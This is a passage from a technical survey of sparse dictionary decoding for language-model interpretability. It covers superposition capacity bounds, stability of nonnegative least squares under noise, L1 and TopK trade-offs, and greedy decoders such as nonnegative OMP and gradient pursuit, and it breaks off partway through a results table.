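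Features in text are not active independently, which can make decoding possible with fewer dimensions than the weak thresholds give. Suppose the million features belong to 1,000 topics with 1,000 features each, and all 100 active features always come from the same topic. By the threshold formula, a decoder given the topic would need 265 dimensions instead of 1,198. Correlations can also make decoding harder, as in the "red car" example.

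Unlike a random dictionary, a trained model can adapt to these patterns. Besides the opposite pairs discussed earlier, Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which related features point in similar directions and help to reconstruct each other. The model in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also lowers its loss by adapting its representation when some features are more common than others. A random dictionary therefore does not set an upper limit on how well a trained model can do on its usual inputs, and it may also be a poor guide to how the model handles rare combinations of features. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps when they occur together but may interfere with reading "Christmas in July".

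Features also differ in strength, which affects separate probes but not exact minimum-sum decoding. A probe can distinguish a weak feature from an absent one only if the interference is less than about half the weak feature's weight. In Vompa's bound, the number of dimensions grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so detecting features at a tenth of the maximum strength takes 100 times as many dimensions as detecting them at full strength.

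It is also unclear whether features are single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some may be inherently multidimensional. If the days of the week lie on a circle, we could count one feature with two dimensions or seven features with one direction each. Vompa favours the second description because a linear probe can still separate Monday from the other days. The choice changes both m and k, so it can change the estimated capacity by a large factor.

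### Storing features and computing with them

A model also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. A simple case is the AND of two features, which is active only when both are. Li and colleagues show that computing the AND of every pair directly, with one threshold unit per pair, requires

d = k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

for typical inputs. This comes to about 20,600 dimensions in the million-feature case, or 13,800 with the more accurate values, nearly three times as many as for reading the features themselves. The threshold has to be low enough to accept the two weakest active features together and high enough to reject the strongest active feature paired with the strongest inactive one.

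Storing the results also takes dimensions. With 100 active features, 4,950 of the roughly 500 billion pairs are active. If every pair were stored as a new feature, minimum-sum decoding would need about 138,000 dimensions to recover them, by the threshold formula.

Shi and colleagues describe a more general limit due to Adler and Shavit. Suppose a network can compute any list of F ANDs, in any order, if only its parameters are changed. Each list needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold on the order of F log F bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, w neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter has only about w² bits, which limits F to order w²/log w. For w = 4,096 that is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants. By contrast, the number of features that the same layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

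A model may still be able to use more than 1.4 million features, because the limit applies to a design that must handle every possible list. A particular list may take much less computation, and a model doesn't need the AND of every pair. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer applies only as many probes as it has neurons, so each layer can read only some of what the residual stream holds, and different layers can read different parts.

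Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a separate question, whether training finds efficient ways to share neurons. Braun and coauthors trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and coauthors then showed that the setup added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

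Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixture. When they trained a 50-neuron network on squared error, it again handled half of the 100 features and dropped the others. Training it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, led it to handle all 100. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

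## Uniqueness when the reconstruction is inexact

A trained autoencoder does not reproduce its activations exactly, so exact uniqueness is not enough. Codes that fit almost equally well must also be close to one another, a property known as stability. For nonnegative codes, a dictionary is stable at sparsity k if some constant L satisfies

‖z − z′‖ ≤ L‖D(z − z′)‖

for every nonnegative k-sparse code z and every nonnegative code z′. If both codes reproduce y to within ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2Lε. With ε = 0, this is property C, which guarantees a finite L. But L may be too large for the bound to be of any use, as it was for directions along a curve.

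One example uses the four directions (1, 0, 0.01), (−1, 0, 0.01), (0, 1, 0.01) and (0, −1, 0.01), which have lengths very close to 1. Their null vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), so property C holds at k = 1, and (3, 0, 0, 0) is the only nonnegative code for its activation (3, 0, 0.03). If noise raises the last coordinate by 0.2, about 7% of the activation's length, the activation becomes (3, 0, 0.23). Every code for it has weights that sum to 23, because each unit of weight adds 0.01 to the last coordinate. Nonnegative least squares may return (13, 10, 0, 0), (3, 0, 10, 10) or any weighted average of the two, all with zero error. The true weights sum to 3, so the other 20 units of weight come from the noise.

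If the directions are steeper, such as (1, 0, 1)/√2 and its three counterparts, the null vector stays the same, but the same noise adds only 0.28 to the total weight.

### How a margin limits the total weight

The two dictionaries differ in how far their directions lie inside a halfspace. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, measure this by the margin τ, the largest number for which some unit vector w satisfies

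⟨w, dⱼ⟩ ≥ τ for every feature j.

For unit-length directions, τ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive exactly when the halfspace condition holds, and it equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the directions. The flat dictionary above has a margin of 0.01, and the steep one 0.71.

A nonnegative code z then satisfies

‖Dz‖ ≥ ⟨w, Dz⟩ ≥ τ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

Large weights therefore cannot cancel one another. The nonnegative least squares reconstruction is never longer than y, so its weights sum to at most ‖y‖/τ. An L1 penalty also limits this sum, but here the sign constraint and the geometry of the dictionary limit it without a penalty.

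Slawski and Hein make the comparison precise for an activation that is pure noise. The squared error is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. Noise has only a small component along any one fixed direction, so the part along w is roughly ⟨w, Dz⟩², which is at least τ²(z₁ + … + zₘ)². The squared error therefore already contains something close to a squared L1 penalty with strength τ².

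A tiny positive margin is not enough to keep nonnegative least squares from fitting noise. For example, with d perpendicular directions in d dimensions, the margin τ is 1/√d. If the activation is pure noise, nonnegative least squares sets each feature's coefficient to the positive part of its inner product with the noise, so about half the features become active.

### Error bounds without a penalty

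Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, prove stability in the form defined above. They assume a robust nullspace property: for some a < 1 and b > 0,

‖v_S‖ ≤ (a/√k)‖v_rest‖₁ + b‖Dv‖

for every vector v and every set S of at most k features, where v_S contains the entries of v in S and v_rest contains the others. This prevents any k entries of a null vector, or of a vector that D maps almost to zero, from being too large compared with the rest. It implies that

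‖z − z′‖ ≤ (A₁/√k)(Σz′ⱼ − Σzⱼ) + A₂b‖D(z − z′)‖

for nonnegative codes z and z′ with z k-sparse, where A₁ and A₂ depend only on a.

If the two codes fit almost equally well, the last term is small, and only the extra total weight in z′ can keep them far apart. Minimum-sum decoding removes this term by choosing a code whose sum is no larger than that of z. A margin controls it without any minimization, because

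Σ⟨w, dⱼ⟩(z′ⱼ − zⱼ) = ⟨w, D(z′ − z)⟩ ≤ ‖D(z′ − z)‖.

If all the ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ equal τ, the extra weight is at most ‖D(z′ − z)‖/τ, which proves stability. If they differ, the proof rescales the directions, and the theorem requires κa < 1, where κ is the largest ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ divided by the smallest. Nonnegative least squares then recovers the true code to within 2L‖e‖, where e is the part of the activation that the true code does not reconstruct. Decoding does not require knowing the size of e.

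Two other results assume random noise and use the fact that such noise has only a small inner product with any one direction. For noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the largest of these inner products is typically about σ√(2 ln m). For unit-length directions, Slawski and Hein's bound on the code ẑ from nonnegative least squares becomes

Σ|ẑⱼ − zⱼ| ≤ (2/φ)(1 + 3/τ²)²(1 + M)·kσ√(2 ln m),

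with probability at least 1 − 2m^(−M²) for any M ≥ 0. The number φ is a lower bound on ‖Dv‖²/‖v_S‖² for vectors v whose total absolute weight outside some set S of k features is at most 3/τ² times the total inside.

Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, obtains a milder dependence on the margin for Gaussian noise:

Σ|ẑⱼ − zⱼ| ≤ (5/τ² + 4/√φ′)·kσ√(2 ln(0.8m/η)),

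with probability at least 1 − η. Here φ′ plays a similar role to φ, and every active weight must exceed a minimum size proportional to σ.

Slawski and Hein also give a bound for a single support S, using the uniqueness certificate described earlier. Let τ(S) be the largest margin by which a unit vector perpendicular to the active directions can have positive inner products with all the others. If the active weights are large enough, the false weight outside S totals at most

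2(1 + M)σ√(2 ln m)/τ(S)²

with high probability. In their best examples that cover every support of size k, τ(S)² still falls in proportion to 1/k.

Foucart and Koslicki (2014) study dictionaries with nonnegative entries in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*. Each column sums to one, so the total weight of the code is fixed when the data are exact. For noisy data they add a penalty, so their method does not rely on the sign constraint alone.

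| Result | Error allowed | Dictionaries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slawski and Hein | random, independent across coordinates | random nonnegative entries, with d at least of order k ln m |
| Meinshausen | Gaussian | directions with clearly positive inner products, or a few blocks of such directions, if φ′ is also positive |
| Foucart and Koslicki, without a penalty | none | nonnegative columns that sum to one, if minimum-sum decoding has a unique solution |
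| Kueng and Jung | any | random zeros and ones, with d at least of order k ln(m/k) |

Most of these dictionaries have directions that overlap positively. If every pair has an inner product of at least s, then τ² is at least s. τ is also at most the length of the directions' mean. For 65,536 random directions that length is about 1/256, so random Gaussian dictionaries do not qualify, whether or not they meet the halfspace condition.

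Meinshausen's main application is finding faulty nodes in a network from losses measured at its endpoints, a problem in which all entries are naturally nonnegative. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, adding a cap on the total weight generally made the results worse.

### Opposite directions can fit the noise

A dictionary with two exactly opposite directions has a margin of zero, so these bounds no longer apply. Flattening the square in the first example completely gives (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the true code is (3, 0, 0, 0) and noise moves the activation from (3, 0) to (3.1, −0.2). Nonnegative least squares can return

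(3.1 + s, s, r, 0.2 + r)

for any nonnegative s and r. It fits the noise exactly, activates a feature that was absent, and leaves both pairs free to grow without limit.

The same happens in large generic dictionaries that fail the halfspace condition. As Slawski and Hein point out, nonnegative least squares then fits every activation with zero error, however much noise it contains. A noisy activation almost never lies in the span of fewer than d feature directions, so an exact fit almost always needs at least d features. In a 4,096-dimensional model, it would use at least 4,096 features where the autoencoder would use 50 or 100. Minimum-sum decoding has the same problem if we require it to reproduce the noisy activation exactly.

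The margin τ can be positive when two directions are nearly opposite, but it is small. It is at most the length of the midpoint between them, which is √((1 + c)/2) for unit-length directions with inner product c. A single pair with inner product −0.9, like those found among dense features, therefore limits τ² to at most 0.05. The factor (1 + 3/τ²)² in Slawski and Hein's bound is then at least 3,721, compared with 16 for the largest possible margin.

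### What an L1 penalty restores, and what it costs

We can instead minimize the squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights. In the flattened example, λ = 0.6 gives the code (2.8, 0, 0, 0). The false feature disappears and the opposite pairs no longer grow, but the weight of the true feature falls from 3.1 to 2.8.

Foucart and Koslicki's version uses the square of the sum, which shows where both effects come from. They minimize

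(z₁ + … + zₘ)² + q‖Dz − y‖².

This is nonnegative least squares with one extra coordinate, where each direction dⱼ becomes (1, √q·dⱼ) and the activation y becomes (0, √q·y). This coordinate gives all the directions a shared positive component, so the extended dictionary has a margin even if D does not. But the extended activation is zero in that coordinate, where the true code would put its total weight, so the fit shrinks the weights. For exact data and nonnegative columns that sum to one, the total fitted weight is at least q/(q + d) times that of the minimum-sum code. Setting q = 99d therefore reduces the total by at most 1%.

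The method also applies to signed codes through the doubled dictionary [D, −D]. For random Gaussian D and a k-sparse signed code z, the sum of the absolute errors is at most a constant times √k‖e‖ plus a shrinkage term proportional to (k/q)‖z‖₁. The penalty thus restores stability even though the sign constraint contributes nothing in this case.

Another option is to minimize the L1 norm subject to a cap on the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh, 2019) gives the standard guarantee. If ‖Dv‖² differs from ‖v‖² by less than about 62% for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries, the error in a k-sparse code is at most a constant times the cap. The guarantee does not require a halfspace, but the cap must be at least as large as the noise.

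With an ordinary L1 penalty, more noise requires more shrinkage of the weights. To keep noise from activating absent features, λ/2 has to exceed the largest inner product between the noise and an inactive direction. If the active directions are perpendicular, each active weight falls by λ/2. If two features are active and their directions have inner product c, both weights fall by (λ/2)/(1 + c), which is ten times λ/2 when c = −0.9.

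The Pythia-160M autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues has 40 active features and a squared error of 0.166. As a rough estimate, if that error were random noise, and the active features had perpendicular directions and equal weights, a penalty strong enough to keep the noise from activating features would lower each weight by about 40%. Refitting the weights by least squares on the selected features would remove this bias.

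### What a fixed number of active features restores

Limiting the code to k features also prevents it from fitting all the noise. With k = 1, the flattened example gives (3.1, 0, 0, 0) without shrinkage. More generally, if the dictionary satisfies the condition of Peng and colleagues with constant γ, two k-sparse codes that reconstruct the same input to within ε differ by at most 2ε/γ.

But a cap on the number of features does not limit their weights. With k = 2, the code (3.1 + s, s, 0, 0) fits equally well for every s. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that something similar affects trained TopK autoencoders. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors. The directions

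cos θ·v + sin θ·u and cos θ·v − sin θ·u

reproduce the activation av for a > 0 if each has weight a/(2cos θ), because their components along u cancel. With cos θ = 0.1, the two directions have an inner product of −0.98 and each needs a weight of 5a. A single feature pointing along v would need a weight of only a. TopK training has no reason to prefer the single feature if both solutions fit within the limit of k, whereas an L1 penalty does.

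In most of the models Delisle and Tan studied, one direction accounts for a very large share of the variance in activations. Separately trained TopK autoencoders reconstructed this direction from different sets of partly aligned features. To measure how much these features cancel outside the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan took the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside it, then divided the sum of these parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. The ratio ranged from 1.9 for Gemma-2-9B to 457 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while random sets of features gave a ratio of about 1.

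Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another training run from 6% to 95%, while barely changing the number of active features or the reconstruction error. This result concerns which dictionary training finds, rather than decoding with a fixed one, but the penalty suppresses the same kind of cancellation. On Pythia-1.4B, however, the strongest penalty reduced the number of active features from 64 to 8 and raised the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction from 23% to 54%.

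### How much autoencoders leave unexplained

The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, it accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore score well by reconstructing this direction and little else. Their Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

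Across their models, autoencoders with 64 active features and an expansion factor of 4 left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error of about 35% to 57% of the typical length of that part of the activation. Many public autoencoders are wider, so their figures may differ. For the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported overall share.

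### Whether the remainder behaves like random noise

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether the activation predicts the reconstruction error, using public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. This result does not rule out random noise, because the activation would contain the noise too. But a linear probe also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It could predict none of this variance if the error were symmetric noise that did not depend on the features present.

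They also found that large autoencoders mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. The size of the error therefore depends on the text, but the random-noise theorems assume that the size does not depend on the code.

Part of the error seems to come from features missing from the dictionary. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error fell as the dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a fixed number of active features. Shrinkage explains only some of the predictable part, since pure shrinkage would give the predicted error a cosine near 1 with the activation, and the measured cosine was about 0.5. Reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this is not clear evidence of shrunken weights, because a least-squares reconstruction is always shorter than its target unless it is exact.

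A missing feature can cause a larger decoding error than random noise of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest inner product between random noise and any of 65,536 directions is about 7% of the noise's length. But if a missing feature's direction has an inner product of 0.5 with that of a related feature in the dictionary, the missing feature can add half its own weight to the related feature's weight every time it occurs. Averaging over many inputs would not remove this error.

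Kueng and Jung's theorem allows for such errors because it assumes nothing about e except its length. But for unit-length directions its constant L is at least 3, so its bound on the error in the recovered code is at least 6‖e‖. If the true code left as much unexplained as the encoder's code does, 6‖e‖ would be at least twice the activation's length. When the active directions are nearly perpendicular, the code is about as long as its reconstruction, so a code of all zeros would also satisfy the bound. Even with an ideal dictionary, the bound would exclude the all-zero code only if the unexplained share fell below about 3%.

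## Greedy decoders with a sign constraint

A cap on the number of active features keeps a code from fitting all the noise, but finding the best code under such a cap is NP-hard. Greedy decoders find an approximate answer by choosing features one at a time. Each choice requires the inner product of every direction with an activation-sized vector, so finding a code with 50 active features takes at least 50 times as much computation as one pass through an encoder of the same size.

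### Matching pursuit and its nonnegative version

Matching pursuit starts with all weights at zero and tracks the residual r, the part of the activation that the code does not yet reproduce. Each step finds the direction whose inner product with r has the largest absolute value. If the directions have unit length, the step adds this inner product to the feature's weight and subtracts the same multiple of the direction from r.

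The residual is then perpendicular to the latest direction, but not necessarily to the earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects this by using least squares to refit the weights of all the chosen features after each step. This makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen direction, so OMP never chooses a feature twice.

Two changes make OMP nonnegative. It chooses the largest positive inner product instead of the largest absolute one, and it refits with nonnegative weights:

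1. Set all weights to zero, let r = y, and start with an empty set S of chosen features.
2. Compute ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ for every feature j outside S. If none is positive, stop.
3. Add the feature with the largest inner product to S.
4. Find the nonnegative weights on S that minimize the squared reconstruction error. Some of them may be zero.
5. Update r, and return to step 2 unless r is small enough or the number of steps has reached its limit.

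Every step lowers the error, because even a small positive weight on the new feature lowers it. If the algorithm stops because no inner product is positive, no change to the nonnegative weights can reduce the error. Nonnegative OMP therefore solves nonnegative least squares over the whole dictionary if it isn't stopped earlier, and any additional sparsity comes from stopping early.

### Both versions on the four-direction dictionary

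Suppose the features are the three coordinate axes and the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3, and the first two features, with weight 1 each, produce the activation (1, 1, 0). The inner products are 1, 1, 0 and 1.155, so both versions of OMP first select the diagonal, an inactive feature. Its best weight is 1.155, which leaves the residual (0.33, 0.33, −0.67).

| Step | Signed OMP adds | Signed code | Nonnegative OMP adds | Nonnegative code |
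|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diagonal | (0, 0, 0, 1.155) | diagonal | (0, 0, 0, 1.155) |
| 2 | axis 3 | (0, 0, −1, 1.732) | axis 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.866) |
| 3 | – | – | axis 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

Signed OMP next chooses the third axis, whose inner product with the residual is −0.67. The refit reproduces the activation exactly, so the algorithm stops with two wrong features active. Nonnegative OMP cannot use the third axis because that inner product is negative, so it takes the first axis, which ties with the second at 0.33. After two steps its support is still wrong and its squared error is 0.5, a quarter of the activation's squared length. The third step adds the second axis, and the refit lowers the diagonal's weight to zero.

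The true code has two active features, but if we stop both algorithms after two steps, neither returns the right support. The signed code looks better because its error is zero. With a limit of k steps, every wrong choice takes the place of an active feature, so a single mistake makes the support wrong. With exact data, it is better to continue until the residual vanishes and then count the nonzero weights. Since (1, 1, 0, 0) is the only nonnegative code for this activation, nonnegative OMP must eventually find it, whatever it chooses along the way.

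Noise complicates this advice, because continuing until the error is zero would fit the noise. If the activation is (1, 1, 0.1), the same three choices give the code (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0.17), in which the diagonal remains active. One compromise is to take a few more than k steps, drop the smallest weights and refit, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0) here.

The refit is essential because without it, nonnegative matching pursuit can add weight but never remove any. After selecting the diagonal, it adds 0.33 to each of the first two axes. It then stops at (0.33, 0.33, 0, 1.155), with a squared error of 0.44, because no inner product is positive. Signed matching pursuit alternates between the diagonal and the third axis and converges to the same wrong code as signed OMP.

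The sign constraint on the refit makes no difference in the table, because ordinary least squares gives the same weights. The constraint does matter for the activation (1, 1, −0.1). After the same three choices, an unconstrained refit returns (1.1, 1.1, 0, −0.17), which fits the noise with a negative weight, while the nonnegative refit returns (1, 1, 0, 0).

Whether a greedy decoder recovers a code also depends on the sizes of the weights, whereas minimum-sum decoding recovers every code on the first two axes. With weights of 3 and 1, the signal's inner product is 3 with the first axis and only 2.31 with the diagonal, so OMP finds the code in two steps. OMP starts with the diagonal only when the smaller weight is more than 73% of the larger.

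### Guarantees for nonnegative OMP

Ramamurthy and colleagues credit the nonnegative version of OMP to Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, who proposed it alongside their uniqueness theorem and proved that it finds a sufficiently sparse code. For unit-length directions, a code is sparse enough if it satisfies the coherence bound k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which also suffices for signed OMP.

To prove it, suppose that every feature chosen so far is active in the true code. The residual r is then Du, where u is the true code minus the current one and is zero outside the true support. Let uᵢ be the entry of u with the largest absolute value. Because of the other entries, ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ can differ from uᵢ by at most (k − 1)μ|uᵢ|. This is less than |uᵢ|, so ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ is nonzero and has the same sign as uᵢ.

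Feature i is still outside S, the set of features already chosen, so uᵢ is its true weight. If it were in S with a positive current weight, the refit would have made ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ zero. If it were in S with a current weight of zero, uᵢ and hence ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ would be positive, and the refit would have raised the weight. The inner product of feature i with the residual is at least (1 − (k − 1)μ)uᵢ, while that of any inactive feature is at most kμuᵢ. The bound on k makes the first number larger, so the next choice is also an active feature. After k steps the algorithm has chosen all the active features, and the refit returns the true weights.

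The four-direction dictionary has a coherence of 0.577, so the bound covers only codes with one active feature. The same limit applies to trained dictionaries with nearly opposite directions.

Shen and Mousavi (2020), in *Exact Support and Vector Recovery of Constrained Sparse Vectors*, give conditions that depend on the support instead of on the worst pair in the dictionary. They study OMP under general constraints on the code, including nonnegativity. A greedy method can take a useful first step only if the constraint lets a single weight move away from zero by itself. Nonnegativity allows this, but some constraints do not, such as requiring the weights to sum to zero.

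For two active features with unit-length directions, let c be the inner product of the two directions, and let a and b be their inner products with some inactive direction. Shen and Mousavi's conditions for recovering every nonnegative code on this support in two steps require the two active directions to be linearly independent, and for every inactive direction they reduce to

a + b < 1 + c, and both a − cb < 1 − c² and b − ca < 1 − c².

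The first inequality ensures a correct first choice, and the other two ensure a correct second choice. For the diagonal in the example, a = b = 0.577 and c = 0, so the first inequality fails because 1.155 is greater than 1. The other two hold. Shen and Mousavi count any wrong choice as a failure, even if a later refit sets its weight to zero. By their definition, the three-step run above fails even though it finds the code.

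For signed codes on two features, the corresponding condition is

|a − cb| + |b − ca| < 1 − c².

The condition for signed OMP is stricter than the nonnegative conditions. With c = 0, a = −0.9 and b = −0.4, its left side is 1.3, and signed OMP fails on some codes, such as those with equal weights. The nonnegative conditions all still hold, because an inactive direction that points away from both active ones never has a positive inner product with the activation. The sign constraint therefore makes greedy recovery easier when two features are active.

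Even the signed theory contained an error for more than two active features. Textbooks presented a general form of the signed condition as both necessary and sufficient for OMP to recover every code on a support. Shen and Mousavi proved that the condition is necessary for one or two active features, but they also constructed a dictionary in which the condition fails and OMP still recovers every code on a support of three.

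### When the sign constraint weakens the guarantee

Ramamurthy and colleagues analyse dictionaries in two parts, with nonnegative weights on the first part and signed weights on the second. If all weights are signed, treating overlaps within each part separately from overlaps between the parts can raise the coherence bound for OMP by up to about a factor of two. With the sign constraint on the first part, this improvement still holds for L1 minimization but not for their greedy decoder, even if the constraint applies to only one active feature.

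An active feature can have a negative inner product with the activation when its weight is small and its direction points away from those of stronger features. Signed OMP can still choose this feature and correct the sign of its weight later, but nonnegative OMP cannot choose it yet.

Consider the directions

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (−2, −2, 1, 0)/3 and (4, 4, −1, 4)/7.

Let the first three features be active with weights 3, 3 and 0.3, so that the activation is (2.8, 2.8, 0.1, 0). The inner products are 2.8, 2.8, −3.7 and 3.19. Signed OMP first chooses the third feature, which is active, then the first two, and recovers the code in three steps. Nonnegative OMP first chooses the fourth feature, which is inactive. After three steps, the refit has removed this feature, but the code is (2.8, 2.8, 0, 0) and still lacks the weak third feature. A fourth step adds it and gives the exact weights.

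### Why average results can still improve

Guarantees of this kind have to cover even unusual codes like the one just described. In a random dictionary, most of the interference cancels, so an active feature rarely has a large negative inner product with the activation. Ignoring negative values therefore seldom excludes a feature that should be chosen, but it does exclude every inactive feature whose inner product is large and negative. As with the linear programs, this is like halving the number of inactive features that compete with the active ones.

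Experiments by Ramamurthy and colleagues fit this explanation. They used 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with nonnegative weights on 50, 100 or 150 of them, and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of active features. For every method, the coherence bounds guaranteed recovery of only one active feature on average, but in practice the methods recovered far larger supports. Using the known signs improved OMP, especially when more of the features were nonnegative, but it improved L1 minimization more.

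In these trials, OMP could continue past k steps until the residual was almost zero or it had chosen as many features as there were dimensions, so it had a chance to recover from wrong choices. Ramamurthy and colleagues also found that dropping the sign constraint from the refit barely affected recovery, and concluded that choosing the right features mattered most.

They saw the same contrast between guarantees and results when repairing damaged photographs. They turned between 5% and 25% of the pixels white, then represented each 8-by-8 patch as a signed combination of wave patterns plus damage of known sign. The bound for OMP covered three active features without the sign constraint and only two with it. Yet OMP restored all five photographs more accurately with the constraint at all five levels of damage, by about 1.2 to 3.6 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure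 of accuracy. L1 minimization with the same constraint was even more accurate.

### Gradient pursuit with a fixed decoder

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) applied a nonnegative greedy method to the fixed decoders of trained sparse autoencoders. The team called this kind of per-input decoding inference-time optimisation and used it to compare dictionaries without also comparing encoders.

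They used gradient pursuit, because the exact least-squares refit in OMP relies on matrix decompositions that run slowly on GPUs. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single step in a good direction:

1. Compute the inner product of every direction with the residual r, and add the feature with the largest one to the chosen set.
2. Let g contain the inner products of the chosen features and zeros elsewhere. This is the direction in which changing the chosen weights reduces the error fastest.
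3. Add sg to the weights, where s = ⟨Dg, r⟩/‖Dg‖². This is the step length that minimizes ‖r − sDg‖².
4. Replace any negative weight with zero.

The inner products from the first stage also provide g, so each step needs little extra work, but the result is less accurate than a full refit. On the four-direction dictionary with the activation (1, 1, 0), gradient pursuit chooses the same three features as nonnegative OMP, but after three steps its code is about (0.33, 0.67, 0, 0.77), with a squared error of 0.26. The diagonal still has the largest weight. The fourth step chooses the first axis again, so it adjusts the weights without adding a feature. Gradient pursuit can therefore return fewer active features than steps, though Google DeepMind found that this rarely happened in practice.

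In the main experiment, the team trained several autoencoders on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, each with a different L1 penalty. They measured loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. At a given number of active features, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the trained encoders. Gradient pursuit did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the improvement depended on the learned directions as well as on the stronger decoder.

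The best dictionary came from the autoencoder whose encoder averaged 99 active features. It outperformed dictionaries from sparser autoencoders even when gradient pursuit used far fewer features. The team saw a similar pattern when they kept the trained encoder and set all but its k largest weights to zero. Results were also similar for other sites and larger models.

These gains do not show that gradient pursuit found the features the model uses. The encoders were trained with an L1 penalty, which shrinks weights, so part of the improvement may come from restoring the weights of features they had already found. They also produced many small weights that counted as active features but contributed little to the reconstruction, which made the encoders look worse at a given level of sparsity.

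The team also compared the two methods' weights for one interpretable feature, with about 40 active features per activation. The weights agreed closely when the feature was strongly active but were almost uncorrelated when it was weakly active. Gradient pursuit tended to give a feature either a substantial weight or none. In a small manual check, neither method's features were clearly easier to interpret. The team did not recommend gradient pursuit as a general replacement for the encoder.

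### Dictionaries made of activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use a greedy decoder to build the dictionary as well. They start with a few common activations and try to reconstruct new ones by matching pursuit. Whenever the error exceeds a threshold, they scale the new activation to length one and add it to the dictionary. Each direction is therefore labeled by the prompt and token that produced it.

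ITDA does not enforce nonnegativity, because it chooses the direction whose inner product has the largest absolute value. With a dictionary of 17,939 directions for Llama 3.1 70B, large negative weights made up 0.000743% of the weights. Small negative weights also occurred, so the codes are not effectively nonnegative, and Leask and colleagues found these small weights hard to interpret.

ITDA's main advantage is that it needs much less training data. Its dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, whereas the autoencoders in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU autoencoders but worse than TopK ones. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available autoencoders. ITDA differs from the autoencoders in both its dictionary and its decoder, so these comparisons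 do not show how well matching pursuit itself performs.

Matching pursuit can also serve as the encoder of a trained autoencoder, as Costa and coauthors proposed in 2025. The selection rule alone then determines the signs of the weights, because a feature's first weight is its inner product with the residual. Choosing the largest positive inner product at every step keeps all weights nonnegative, while choosing the largest absolute value allows negative ones. Without a refit, the nonnegative rule can still get stuck, as in the four-direction example, unless training produces directions that prevent this.

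### OMP on sparse decoders

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) measures how much OMP improves on trained encoders and how long it takes. Each decoder direction in these autoencoders has only a few nonzero entries, at fixed positions given by a random expander graph, so the inner products take less computation.

With the decoders fixed and the same number of active features, OMP reduced the reconstruction error by 15% to 25% compared with the encoder in every setting on Pythia-70M. For an ordinary dense decoder, the error fell from 34% of the activation's length to 27%. Two other methods also reduced the error, but by less than OMP. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly takes a gradient step and keeps the k largest weights, while CoSaMP adds many candidate features at once, refits and then removes the weakest. Both are usually competitive with OMP when the data have an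 exactly sparse code, but activations do not have one in a learned dictionary.

OMP also preserved the models' predictions better. With seven nonzero entries per direction, loss recovered rose from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. With 102 entries per direction, the gains were only 0.014 and 0.040. For dense decoders with the same number of learned values, the gains were between 0.003 and 0.007. But those dense dictionaries had only 240 or 816 directions in 2,048 dimensions. A dictionary with fewer directions than dimensions usually has no null vectors, so these results are weak evidence about decoding an overcomplete one.

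Adding several features before each refit makes OMP faster but less accurate. The next table gives results for Pythia-70M with 4,096 features, 64 of them active, in 512 dimensions, and seven nonzero entries per direction. It gives the error as a fraction of the activation's length.

| Decoder | Refits | Reconstruction error | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMP, 1 feature at a time | 64 | 0.458 | 13,305 |
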